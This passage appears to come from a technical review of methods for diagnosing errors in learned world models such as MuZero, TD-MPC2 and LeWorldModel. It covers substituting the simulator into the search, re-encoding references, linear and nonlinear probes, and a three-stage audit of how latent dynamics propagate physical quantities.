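The second use is to replace the dynamics function g with the simulator and the encoder throughout the search. The search stores a simulator snapshot at every node. To add a node, it restores the parent's snapshot, takes one real step, collects the real reward, encodes the new observation and applies the heads to the encoding.

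In both uses, the reference draws on information that g doesn't have. Suppose the encoder of a lunar lander ignores sideways speed, so a lander drifting towards the pad and one drifting away from it get the same latent state. Ten steps later the two landers are in visibly different places, and the value head reads 8 from one re-encoded state and 2 from the other. But g starts from the same latent state and receives the same actions in both cases, so it must give both the same value. Its best guess is 5, which leaves a value gap of 3 each time. In general,

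$$\mathbb E\big[(f_v(z^k)-f_v(e^k))^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f_v(e^k)\mid z^0,a^1,\dots,a^k\big)\big]$$

Retraining g alone can't bring the gap below this floor. Randomness in the environment raises the floor in the same way. If the encoder always omits something, such as the fuel level, the gap doesn't reveal the error, because both latent states lack that information.

### MuZero with the simulator in its search

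Hamrick and colleagues carried out the best-known substitution. They trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pac-Man clone called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three control tasks with simulated bodies. For every task except Go, they then replaced the learned model with the simulator and varied the number of simulations per move up to 625, compared with between 10 and 50 during training.

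According to the pseudocode in their appendix, the prediction heads compute a new node's policy and value from its latent state. The simulator therefore replaces the transitions and rewards, but the search still depends on learned values and on the encoder that produces the latent states.

The rank correlation between search size and score measures how consistently scores rose with more simulations. A correlation of 1 means they always rose, even if only slightly.

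| Task | Correlation with the learned model | Correlation with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot (a double pendulum) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 (not significant) | 0.48 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hero | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

More search helped in six of the seven tasks with the simulator, but clearly helped in only two with the learned model. The simulator's median gain was only about 2 percentage points, but this is measured against the ordinary agent, which uses a small search, so it understates the effect of the model on large searches. At 625 simulations, the learned model scored a median of 4.7 points below the ordinary agent, so the two medians are almost 7 points apart.

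Ms. Pacman was the exception, with a score that more than doubled. The four frames the agent sees don't show how long the ghosts will stay edible, but a search in the simulator can determine this by playing moves forward. In terms of the lander example, part of the gain comes from removing the floor, which improving g could not have done.

They also tested Minipacman agents on unseen mazes after training on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes. With the learned model, scores began to fall at 125 simulations. With the simulator, they rose for longer and fell only at 3,125, but they levelled off far below the score of an agent trained on such mazes. The decline despite exact transitions suggests that errors in the value and policy predictions also do more damage as the search grows.

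### Breadth-first search exposes the values

A second planner made these errors much easier to see. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignores the policy head and scores each action by the highest value found below it, whereas MuZero's search averages those values. The planner then takes the action with the highest score.

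Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, whether it used the learned model or the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once. Choosing the action whose outcome had the highest value was much worse than following the policy head without search. The simulator runs didn't use g, so g can't have caused the collapse in those runs.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that values are least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. The policy head's prior normally steers the search away from such actions, so these errors stay hidden. This fits He and colleagues' finding that this prior keeps the search where predicted rewards are accurate.

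Even small errors can do this. Sokoban's discount in these experiments is 0.99, so a wasted move that the agent must later undo delays the final reward by two steps and lowers its value by about 2%. A value head with errors of 5% will often rank the wasted move above a useful one. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it favours actions whose values are overestimated. If five actions are equally good and their value errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 on average.

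Breadth-first search differed from the original in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the collapse how much came from rare actions and how much from the maximum. Removing the policy prior probably doesn't explain all of it, because He and colleagues' unguided search, which also lacked a value head, worked with the simulator in other games. The "value function" at fault here also consists of two networks, the encoder and the value head. If the encoder blurs the difference between a box beside a wall and a box stuck in a corner, retraining the value head won't restore it.

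### Unrolled states in a region of their own

Substitution gives the heads encoded states at depths where they normally receive unrolled ones, so it matters how far apart the two kinds are. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues found that they can be very far apart. The researchers trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The latent states had only four or eight numbers, which made them easy to plot. For one successful run, the researchers encoded every real observation, then encoded only the first and unrolled g along the same actions.

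Across experiments, De Vries and colleagues repeatedly saw the two paths separate, with the unrolled one running through a completely different region of the latent space. Their plots show three dimensions of a linear projection, which can bring points closer together but can't push them apart, so the separation also exists in the full latent space.

They then "blindfolded" the agents, letting them see a real observation only every few steps and plan from unrolled states in between. All of them still solved the task when they saw one observation in ten, although training had unrolled g for only three steps. MountainCar is a forgiving test, since pushing in the direction the car is already moving works well and that direction changes only a few times per run. The blindfold results also come from a single training run per agent. Even so, these agents chose good enough actions from latent states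 that were far from the encoded ones.

Hu and Xu made a more demanding comparison, between the standard, value-predictive version of their VPFlow agent and a state-predictive version, which trains the dynamics to match the encoding of what actually followed.

The state-predictive version reduced latent error by one to eight orders of magnitude on the four datasets compared, but the success rate didn't improve on any of them. On scene-play, where a robot arm handles a cube, buttons, a drawer and a window, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%.

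Hu and Xu measured the value gap on a version of this task with camera images. Starting from an encoded state, they ran each agent's own actions for 16 steps in both the simulator and that agent's learned model. The value-predictive agent had the larger latent error but usually the smaller value gap. Both agents' value heads estimate the same quantity, so their gaps are comparable. However, Hu and Xu used only successful episodes, which excludes cases where a large value gap might have caused a failure.

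### Why the state-predictive version failed

A low latent error can result from a collapsed encoder. Hu and Xu's state-predictive loss also trains the encoder, which can make prediction easy by giving different images nearly the same latent state. On a task of moving one cube, again from images, latent error fell almost to zero while success fell from 79.2% to 0%. If measured by re-encoding, this agent's dynamics would appear nearly perfect.

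In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused the same failure by removing the loss term that keeps LeWorldModel's encodings spread out. Latent error five steps ahead fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task.

Collapse doesn't explain all of VPFlow's results. When Hu and Xu added a term against collapse to the state-predictive version, that version improved on the image tasks but still did worse than the value-predictive one. The drop on scene-play can't come from collapse, because the encoder passes the observation through unchanged on tasks without images.

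A difference in how the value heads are trained may explain part of that drop. The value-predictive version trains its heads on predicted latent states, which are what the heads receive during planning, while the state-predictive version trains them only on encoded states. Its planner also tries actions that aren't in the recordings, which may lead to less accurate predicted states that the heads haven't been trained on. Training the heads on both kinds of state would show how much this matters. Until then, the result is strong evidence that low latent error isn't enough for good planning, but weaker evidence that predicting states is itself harmful.

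### The part of the error that changes the choice

A planner compares actions, so an error that affects all of them equally may do no harm. Min and colleagues make this precise with models that aren't value-equivalent. Most are joint-embedding models like LeWorldModel, one is DreamerV3, and all plan towards the encoding of a goal image.

From one saved simulator state, Min and colleagues run K action sequences. Write z_j for the predicted latent state at the end of sequence j and e_j for the re-encoded one, with bars for averages over the K sequences. The mean squared latent error then splits exactly into two parts:

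$$\frac1K\sum_j\|z_j-e_j\|^2=\underbrace{\|\bar z-\bar e\|^2}_{\text{common to all actions}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j\|(z_j-\bar z)-(e_j-\bar e)\|^2}_{\text{action-relative}}$$

Suppose the goal is at (4, 0) and two actions really lead to (1, 0) and (3, 0). The planner minimises squared distance to the goal, so it should choose the second action.

| Predicted outcomes | Common error | Action-relative error | Costs | Choice |
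|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9 and 1 | Second |
| (1, 10) and (3, 10) | 100 | 0 | 109 and 101 | Second |
| (11, 0) and (13, 0) | 100 | 0 | 49 and 81 | First |
| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 and 9 | First |

The error of 100 in the second row is harmless, but the error of 4 in the last row reverses the choice. The third row shows that an error common to all actions can also do harm. If d is the common error, it changes the difference in cost between actions i and j by 2⟨d, z_i − z_j⟩, so only its component along the difference between the two outcomes matters. This formula assumes that the cost is a squared distance. MuZero's value head is nonlinear, and a common error can change the actions' values by different amounts.

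To test which part matters in practice, Min and colleagues used 256 starting states in each of four tasks and 300 action sequences per state. For four kinds of model, they used the re-encoded outcomes to correct either the common part or the action-relative part. The common part was clearly larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the smaller, action-relative part still gave better results, as the ranking of the sequences agreed more closely with their physical distance from the goal and the 30 best-ranked sequences ended closer to it. Correcting the common part was not clearly better in any combination.

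Three qualifications apply. First, correcting the action-relative part uses 300 true latent states, while correcting the common part uses only their average. Second, in a separate LeWorldModel experiment that executed the chosen actions, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. Third, the size of each part depends on which actions one compares. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a planner's search and were probably similar to one another. With four sequences per state that were more varied, the action-relative part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations.

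Even a falling action-relative error can mislead. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between actions relative to the real ones, and c the cosine of the angle between the two sets of differences (here g is a number, not the dynamics function). The action-relative error, as a fraction of the real differences' squared size, is

$$Q=1+g^2-2gc=(1-c^2)+(g-c)^2$$

If c is 0.3, the predicted differences point mostly in the wrong direction. With g = 1 the error is 1.4, but shrinking the predicted differences to g = 0.3 lowers the error to 0.91 without correcting their direction. Min and colleagues saw this when a model was trained further on squared latent error for a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. At 20 steps ahead, g fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear improvement in direction.

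### Scoring the same plans with their real outcomes

Re-encoding can also separate a prediction problem from an encoder problem. Min and colleagues ranked the same 300 sequences twice, by predicted outcome and by re-encoded real outcome, and correlated each ranking with physical distance from the goal. For LeWorldModel, with 64 starting states per task, the results were:

| Task | Ranking by predicted outcome | Ranking by re-encoded outcome |
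|---|---|---|
| Moving a jointed arm | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Moving between two rooms | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Moving a cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

For the arm, the encoder preserves almost everything the ranking needs, and prediction loses about half of it. For the cube, even the real outcomes give a useless ranking, so better dynamics couldn't help. The fault is in the encoder or in using latent distance to measure progress. All five kinds of model failed on the cube in this way.

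An apparent dynamics error may also come from the encoder's input. For one of the other models, ranking the arm sequences by predicted outcome gave a correlation of 0.444. When Min and colleagues gave the encoder all the real frames available before the starting state, the correlation rose to 0.718, though the trained dynamics were unchanged.

For MuZero, the equivalent test would rank action sequences by real rewards plus the value of the re-encoded final state.

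### True dynamics in an unchanged search

In the IMWM study, Gao and colleagues let the search explore different sequences. When they used the true dynamics with LeWorldModel's encoder, success rose by 10.6 points on the cube task and fell by 2.2 on the two-room task. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the fall is about one standard error if we treat the runs as independent, and it may be due to chance.

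Gao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the search, which had sampled no sequence that reached the goal. As evidence, they kept the learned dynamics and added a second model, trained on demonstrations, that suggests and scores promising actions. Success rose to 94.7% on the cube task and 99.2% on the two-room task, well above the earlier rates with the true dynamics.

"Search failure" may be too narrow a label, though. The planner works in rounds, each sampling new sequences around the best ones so far. It ranks sequences by their latent distance from the goal, so if this distance is a poor guide, the planner concentrates its samples in the wrong place. Min and colleagues found this distance uninformative on the cube task in the same kind of model. Gao and colleagues report that when some sampled sequences did reach the goal, ranking by distance almost always put one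 of them first. Both findings could hold if the distance is reliable near the goal and uninformative further away. Some of the failures would then come from the encoder and its distance measure, which the swap left in place.

A small gain from true dynamics therefore has at least two possible explanations: the learned dynamics were already good enough, or the rest of the agent couldn't use better ones. Repeating the swap with a larger search or better suggestions helps tell them apart.

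### When re-encoding is a fair reference

Three conditions decide how much weight a re-encoding result can bear.

Unrolled and encoded states should occupy similar regions of the latent space, because otherwise latent error mostly measures the offset between the regions. One can check this by comparing the distance from each unrolled state to its nearest encoded neighbour with the usual distance between encoded neighbours. MuZero has no loss that pulls the two kinds of state together, and de Vries and colleagues' agents were far from meeting this condition. The value gap is still meaningful when the regions differ, because it depends only on the value head's output for each state.

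The agent should also be able to observe everything in the simulator that affects the future. This is nearly true in Go, but not in Ms. Pacman when the agent sees only four frames. If something is hidden, such as the ghosts' timer, one can draw its value from all the settings that fit what the agent has seen before running the actions. Averaging the re-encoded values over these draws gives a reference that doesn't depend on knowing the hidden setting. The same averaging works for random events, provided the simulator doesn't replay the same random numbers each time.

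Finally, the heads must be reliable on both kinds of state, which can be tested against real returns. Suppose the agent's own policy earns an average return of 10 from a state, and the value head predicts 9 from the unrolled state but 6 from the re-encoded one. The value gap is 3, but the unrolled state gives the better estimate, and a search with re-encoded states would be less accurate despite its perfect transitions. MuZero unrolls only five steps in training, so there is no direct reason to trust the values of states unrolled further. The values of encoded states can also be wrong after unusual actions, as breadth-first search showed.

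If all three conditions hold and the re-encoded values are closer to real returns, a value gap that grows with depth is good evidence that the dynamics function is at fault, given this encoder and these heads. The evidence is stronger if substituting re-encoded states also improves play at the same search budget.

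## Reading the latent state with probes

Re-encoding compares one latent state with another, so its result always depends on the encoder. A probe is a small predictor, fitted after training, that takes a latent state and estimates a quantity in the simulator, such as the ball's position in Breakout or a lunar lander's sideways speed. Researchers can then check the estimate against the simulator's true value. A good estimate shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that the agent uses it.

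### Fitting a probe and scoring it

To fit a probe, one freezes the agent's networks, plays many episodes, and stores each latent state alongside the quantity of interest. One then trains the probe to predict the quantity from the latent state on most of the episodes and tests it on the rest. Each episode must go entirely into the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe could otherwise score well by memorising the frame before the test frame.

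The usual score compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (q_i-\hat q_i)^2}{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}$$

Here q is the true quantity, q̂ is the probe's estimate and q̄ is the average of q. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe only as accurate as always guessing q̄ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Most probes are linear or small neural networks. An invertible linear change to the latent coordinates doesn't affect the best linear probe's score, because the probe can undo the change. A nonlinear change can ruin the score without destroying any information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this in their cart-and-pole simulation by passing the true state through an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes scored poorly on the result, but a small neural network still recovered the state perfectly.

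### Four claims about one quantity

Suppose a lunar lander keeps crashing and an engineer suspects that its agent mishandles sideways speed. This suspicion could mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The latent state contains the speed | Fit a probe and test it on new episodes | Shuffled labels, control tasks, raw observations, an untrained network |
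| The agent uses the speed | Remove or change it in the latent state and see whether the agent acts differently | Make an equally large change in a random direction |
| Unrolling changes the speed correctly | Apply the probe to unrolled states and compare with the simulator | Apply the same probe to the re-encoded real outcome |
| Losing the speed caused the crashes | Supply the speed and see whether the crashes stop | Make the same change without supplying the speed |

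A high probe score is evidence only that the latent state contains the speed. It implies little about the dynamics, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed by giving a planner the true state and adding noise to its transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1 while the planner's return fell.

### Is the information really there?

The simplest control shuffles the true values so that each latent state is paired with a value from another moment. A probe trained on these pairs should fail on new episodes. If it succeeds, the test is leaking information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a version of this control as a baseline. Their probes recovered positions with 0–7% of the control's error in most conditions, and velocities with 3–22%.

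Shuffling doesn't show how much of a flexible probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this for language models with a control task that gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% of parts of speech and 90% of the random labels right, its selectivity is only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that one then can't tell whether the probe relied on the structure of interest. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural network probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

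A control task for an Atari agent could divide the screen into cells, assign each cell a random number, and train the probe to predict the number of the cell containing the ball. A probe that does well can compute almost any function of the ball's position. If it also predicts where the ball will land, it may be computing the landing point from the ball's position rather than reading it from the latent state.

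*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a representation by how compactly one can describe the labels given that representation, and argues that this score needs no tuning of the probe.

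Even a selective probe may reveal nothing about what the network learned. In their definition of a world model, Li and colleagues count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. They call it emergent only if such a function can't easily recover it from the output either. By this standard, a position's value in MuZero's latent state isn't emergent, because training requires the value head to output it.

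### Probes of models that predict the screen

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied several of these controls to IRIS and DIAMOND, two Atari models that learn to predict future frames. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from an image. Zhang took the true positions and scores from the game's memory and fitted probes to every layer. The best linear probes for Breakout had these R² scores:

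| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score directly from the pixels, so those two columns aren't evidence of learning. The ball is better evidence, but the failed probes scored far below 0, which suggests that they overfitted, and a better-regularised probe might recover more from the pixels. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 while a neural network scored 0.91, so a linear probe alone would have missed this information.

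### Does the agent use the information?

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use by deletion. If a linear probe reads a quantity along a direction w, one can remove that direction from the latent state:

$$\tilde z = z-\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

One repeats this with new probes until no probe succeeds, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes. For MuZero, the check should cover the whole search, because the value head may not use the lander's sideways speed at the root while the dynamics function g needs it to predict where the lander will be ten steps later.

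Deleting the speed from the latent state can mislead in two ways. A nonlinear trace of the speed may survive, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the agent ignores it. The edited latent state may also be unlike any the networks have processed, which alone may change behaviour. Deleting random directions of the same size shows how large this side effect is.

One can also change the quantity instead of deleting it. Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This evidence is weak because a larger shift in almost any direction is likely to change a network's output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, not whether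 the predicted ball moved to the right place.

Liu and Chen (2026) set a much stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their model predicts the motion of two colliding objects and has a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edited this state once to give one object a new velocity, then let the model run for 12 steps without further help. The edit had to produce the trajectory that the simulator gives for the new velocity and leave unaffected quantities alone. It also had to do better than no edit, a random edit, and an edit meant for a different change.

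Velocity edits confined to four dimensions passed the controls, and the result met a replication rule, set in advance, that required success in two of three newly trained models. Position edits failed the controls. Liu and Chen had included trajectories with altered velocities in the model's training, which may have made velocity edits easier.

A similar test of MuZero could edit the latent state so that the ball in Pong heads for the other side of the screen. When the model unrolls from the edited state, the policy head should favour moving the paddle that way, and the predicted value should fall if the paddle can't get there in time.

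### A quantity may rightly be missing

IRIS and DIAMOND have to reproduce the screen, so losing the score is an error in those models. MuZero doesn't have to reproduce the screen, and its encoder can discard the score display in Breakout and still predict every value perfectly, because the points already earned affect future rewards only through the bricks that remain. A probe's failure to recover a quantity is therefore evidence of an error in a value-equivalent model only if that quantity matters for value.

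The simulator can show whether it does. One takes two states s₁ and s₂ that differ only in the quantity, plays out the same policy from each, and compares the average returns, v₁ and v₂. If the encoder gives both states the same latent state, the value head must output the same number v̂ for both, and

$$\max\big(|\hat v-v_1|,\;|\hat v-v_2|\big)\;\ge\;\frac{|v_1-v_2|}{2}$$

For the merged outcomes worth 10 and 6 in the earlier example, the bound is 2, and no change to g or the heads can lower it. If the returns are equal under every policy the planner needs to evaluate, losing the information is harmless. Comparing the two latent states directly is also more reliable than inferring from a failed probe that the information is gone, because if the states differ, the encoder has kept some trace of the quantity, even if no probe can decode it.

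Probing for the wrong quantity can also make a good representation look bad. Suppose the values depend only on the signed distance between the ball and the paddle, and the latent state contains just that distance. If the two positions are independent and have equal variance, the best linear probe for the ball's position gets an R² of 0.5. An engineer might conclude that the encoder has lost half of the information about the ball, although it has kept everything the values depend on.

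### What probes have found in MuZero

Few researchers have probed MuZero itself, and there seems to be no published study that fits numerical probes to an unmodified MuZero agent. De Vries and colleagues came close when they plotted the latent states of small agents on MountainCar. The encoder largely preserved the layout of the car's positions and velocities, though it stretched some regions and compressed others. It also moved some neighbouring states far apart. These states had almost the same position and velocity but very different values, because the car needs many steps to get from one to the other.

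In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) came closest to probing a full-sized agent. They trained MuZero on Chaser and Climber, two games with automatically generated levels, and added a decoder that turned latent states into images. They blocked the decoder's training signal from reaching the rest of the agent, so the decoder acted as a probe.

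In Chaser, the decoded images placed the player's character precisely at the current time step but not after five unrolled steps. An agent trained with a reconstruction loss kept track of the character throughout. The character's position surely affects the value in this game, so losing track of it is an error even for a value-equivalent model. Anand and colleagues suggest that rewards alone may not be enough to learn even the dynamics a task requires.

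But they judged the images by eye, and the decoder may be partly to blame. They trained it on the mean squared error over all pixels, which can be low even if a small character is missing. To address this problem, Anand and colleagues added a penalty on the worst pixel to the reconstruction loss. The character's position might also survive unrolling in a form that this decoder couldn't read. Guei and colleagues later decoded latent states from more games, but trained their decoders together with the agent.

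### An audit in three stages

The most developed protocol for separating what the encoder captures from what unrolling does to it comes from Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. The researcher first chooses a quantity q, a number of steps, and a set of starting states and actions. The reference is how the environment changes q:

$$(\mathcal K_a q)(x)=\mathbb E\big[q(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x,\ \mathrm{do}(A_t=a)\big]$$

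The "do" means that the experimenter sets the action. This avoids the problem in the forest example, where the agent's choice of action revealed which bear it had met. The audit then has three stages, and a model has to pass each before the next one counts:

1. Capture: the probe must read q from encoded real states that it wasn't fitted on.
2. Real effect: different actions are run in the simulator from the same state. When the probe reads the encoded real outcomes, it must detect how the actions changed q.
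3. Propagation: the model unrolls the same actions, and the probe reads the result. Vakalis compares the predicted effects with the real ones, with a prediction of no effect, and with the probe's reading of the real outcome.

To read the real outcome, one re-encodes it and applies a probe instead of the value head. Vakalis calls this reading the environment-endpoint oracle. If the probe misreads the real outcome too, one shouldn't attribute the whole error to the dynamics.

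The real-effect stage is often harder to pass than capture, because actions may change q only slightly. Suppose a robot's speed varies between states with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, so its R² is 0.64. If the difference between the speeds that two actions lead to has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the probe's errors on the two outcomes are independent, the probe's R² for that difference is −7.

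An error bound explains why capture comes first:

$$\|\hat q_h-q_h\|\le \|B_h\|P_{0:h}\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{cap},0}+\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\|B_h\|P_{t+1:h}\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{op},t}+\tau_{C,t})+\tau_{q,h}$$

The left side is the error in q after h steps. ε_cap is the capture error at the start, ε_op is the error added by each transition, and the τ terms are approximation errors. P measures how much the environment can amplify an error over the remaining steps, and B_h converts the result into an error in q.

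Suppose ‖B_h‖ is 1, the τ terms are zero, and errors can grow by 20% per step. A capture error of 0.1 can then grow to 0.25 after five steps, even if every transition is perfect. With perfect capture and an error of 0.1 in each transition, the bound after five steps is 0.74. So we can't attribute a wrong prediction to the dynamics until we know the capture error is small.

Vakalis fixed the probes and the pass marks before scoring any model. The procedure handled ten artificial test cases correctly, including one with perfect capture but wrong dynamics and another where the information was absent.

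### Results for TD-MPC2

Vakalis first used a coarser measure, which skips the stages and compares the probe's reading of the unrolled state with the true outcome. This operator error can come from the encoder or the dynamics. The test covered the five sizes of TD-MPC2 its developers have released, on a task where a simulated cheetah runs as fast as possible.

Return fell as operator error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicted rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model predicted rewards almost as well as any other, but it had the highest operator error and its return collapsed.

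With only five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other except for one swapped neighbouring pair. Random rankings would give a correlation at least this negative 5 times in 120. The five models also share one training recipe, so they aren't independent. Vakalis treats the result as a warning sign rather than a rule for choosing models.

Operator error may also include errors that value equivalence allows. When Vakalis limited the measure to directions that affect value, the restricted measure ranked the five models in the same order as their Bellman errors. The full measure agreed with that ranking only weakly (a correlation of 0.30), so most of what it adds concerns quantities that the values don't constrain. Errors in these quantities might have caused the low returns, or both might have a common cause, such as poor training of the largest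 model.

A second comparison tested whether training on rewards and values makes the dynamics more accurate. Vakalis trained three LeWorldModel runs on the same cheetah without rewards. Their operator error was 0.38, compared with 0.84 for TD-MPC2. The gap remained when Vakalis used neural-network probes, and it widened when the test included only quantities that probes could read well from both models. But the two models take different kinds of input, and the comparison included only one run for each of two versions of TD-MPC2.

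Vakalis then applied the full audit to three independently trained runs of TD-MPC2, but it couldn't determine how accurate their dynamics were. On states from a trained policy, the larger snapshots of all three runs passed the capture stage, but the probes couldn't detect the real effects of the actions. On states from random actions, the same snapshots failed the capture stage. The probes had passed an earlier test on a broad set of 17 state variables, but this evidently didn't guarantee that they could measure small changes in one of them.

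### Capture without propagation in other models

LeWorldModel passed the first two stages, so Vakalis could assess its dynamics. It is a different kind of model, with no value function, so its results can't be transferred to MuZero, but they do show that capture and propagation don't always occur together. Vakalis also tested PreJEPA, which predicts the features of a pretrained image network. The quantity was the cheetah's speed in one task and the speed of a spinning hinge in the other, both after five steps.

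| Model and task | Training runs | Capture R² | Real effect R² | Predicted effect R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, cheetah | 3 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, cheetah | 5 | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| LeWorldModel, spinning hinge | 3 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On the cheetah, LeWorldModel's predicted effects were much worse than predicting no effect. Yet its latent state moved in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 between the predicted and real changes, so a comparison of whole latent states would have made the model look good. The error was concentrated in the part of the latent state that encodes speed, where the predicted change was almost unrelated to the real one and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For unrelated changes that are g times too large, the earlier formula for action-relative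 error gives an R² of −g². That is about −2.9 to −6.8 here, which is close to the measured scores.

PreJEPA had the opposite fault and predicted almost no effect. On the spinning hinge, only one of the three LeWorldModel runs did worse than predicting no effect. But in every row of the table, all the runs were less accurate than the probe's reading of the real outcome. LeWorldModel had done better than TD-MPC2 on operator error, so judging the same kind of model by that coarse measure and by the audit can lead to very different conclusions.

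Vakalis limits these conclusions to two tasks, with one quantity in each, and a horizon of five steps. A more flexible probe might find information that these probes missed. The audit also doesn't show that a planner uses the quantity, or that choosing models by their audit results would improve returns. Vakalis separately tests whether disagreement between models can warn of such errors.

### Equal probe scores, unequal success

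The agent may fail even if probes recover everything the task needs. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained variants of LeWorldModel on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. They used the same planner and linear probes for every variant.

| Variant | Success | State R² | Action R² | Action towards a goal R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
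| Also predicts the action between two states | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Also predicts actions, rewards and values | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Also predicts actions between states and towards a goal | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| LeWorldModel without the term that prevents collapse | 2.0% | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 |

The probes easily detected the collapsed model. Among the other four models, no probe score differed by more than 0.03, but success rates ranged over 43 points. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the planner's cost function, the distance between latent states. Two models can contain the same information while the latent distance to the goal ranks action sequences correctly in only one of them. The rank correlation between latent distance and real distance from the goal was 0.28 for LeWorldModel and 0.41 to 0.42 for the three variants with extra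 predictions.

This explanation is incomplete, because those three variants had almost the same correlation but their success rates ranged from 64.0% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues also trained each variant only once, for a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best variant reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the published result for LeWorldModel.

MuZero's value head could fail in a similar way, although MuZero doesn't plan with latent distances. A newly fitted probe may recover the ball's position from a latent state for which the value head predicts the wrong value. The high probe score would then suggest that the error is in the head, since the encoder has kept the information.

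To show that a missing quantity caused a failure, one has to supply it and see whether performance recovers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for models trained on images to swing up a pole. Probes recovered velocities much less accurately from these models than from models trained on the true state, so the researchers retrained the image models with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder.

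With the extra input, the probe's velocity error for LeWorldModel fell from about 10% of the control's error to 1%, but the score rose only from 151 to 178. A version that received the full state scored 757, so the poor velocity information was a defect but explained little of the failure. For TD-MPC2, the extra input raised the agreement between unrolled and encoded states after ten steps from 30% to 81%, but the score changed little. The missing velocities had therefore caused much of the mismatch between latent states without doing much harm to play.

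The same experiment could show why MuZero gained so much from the simulator in Ms. Pacman. If retraining the agent with the ghosts' timer as an extra input produced a similar gain, then the missing timer, not errors in g, probably caused the original shortfall.

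## Training the latent state to match observations

A probe can only read what the latent state already contains. Researchers can instead change the training so that every latent state can be compared with a real observation or the encoding of one. This makes latent states much easier to check, but it also produces a different agent from the one that failed.

### The two extra losses

As before, zᵏ is the latent state after k unrolled steps, and eᵏ is the encoding of the observation that really followed. A decoder d turns a latent state into an observation. The reconstruction loss compares decoded observations with real ones, and the consistency loss compares unrolled latent states with encoded ones:

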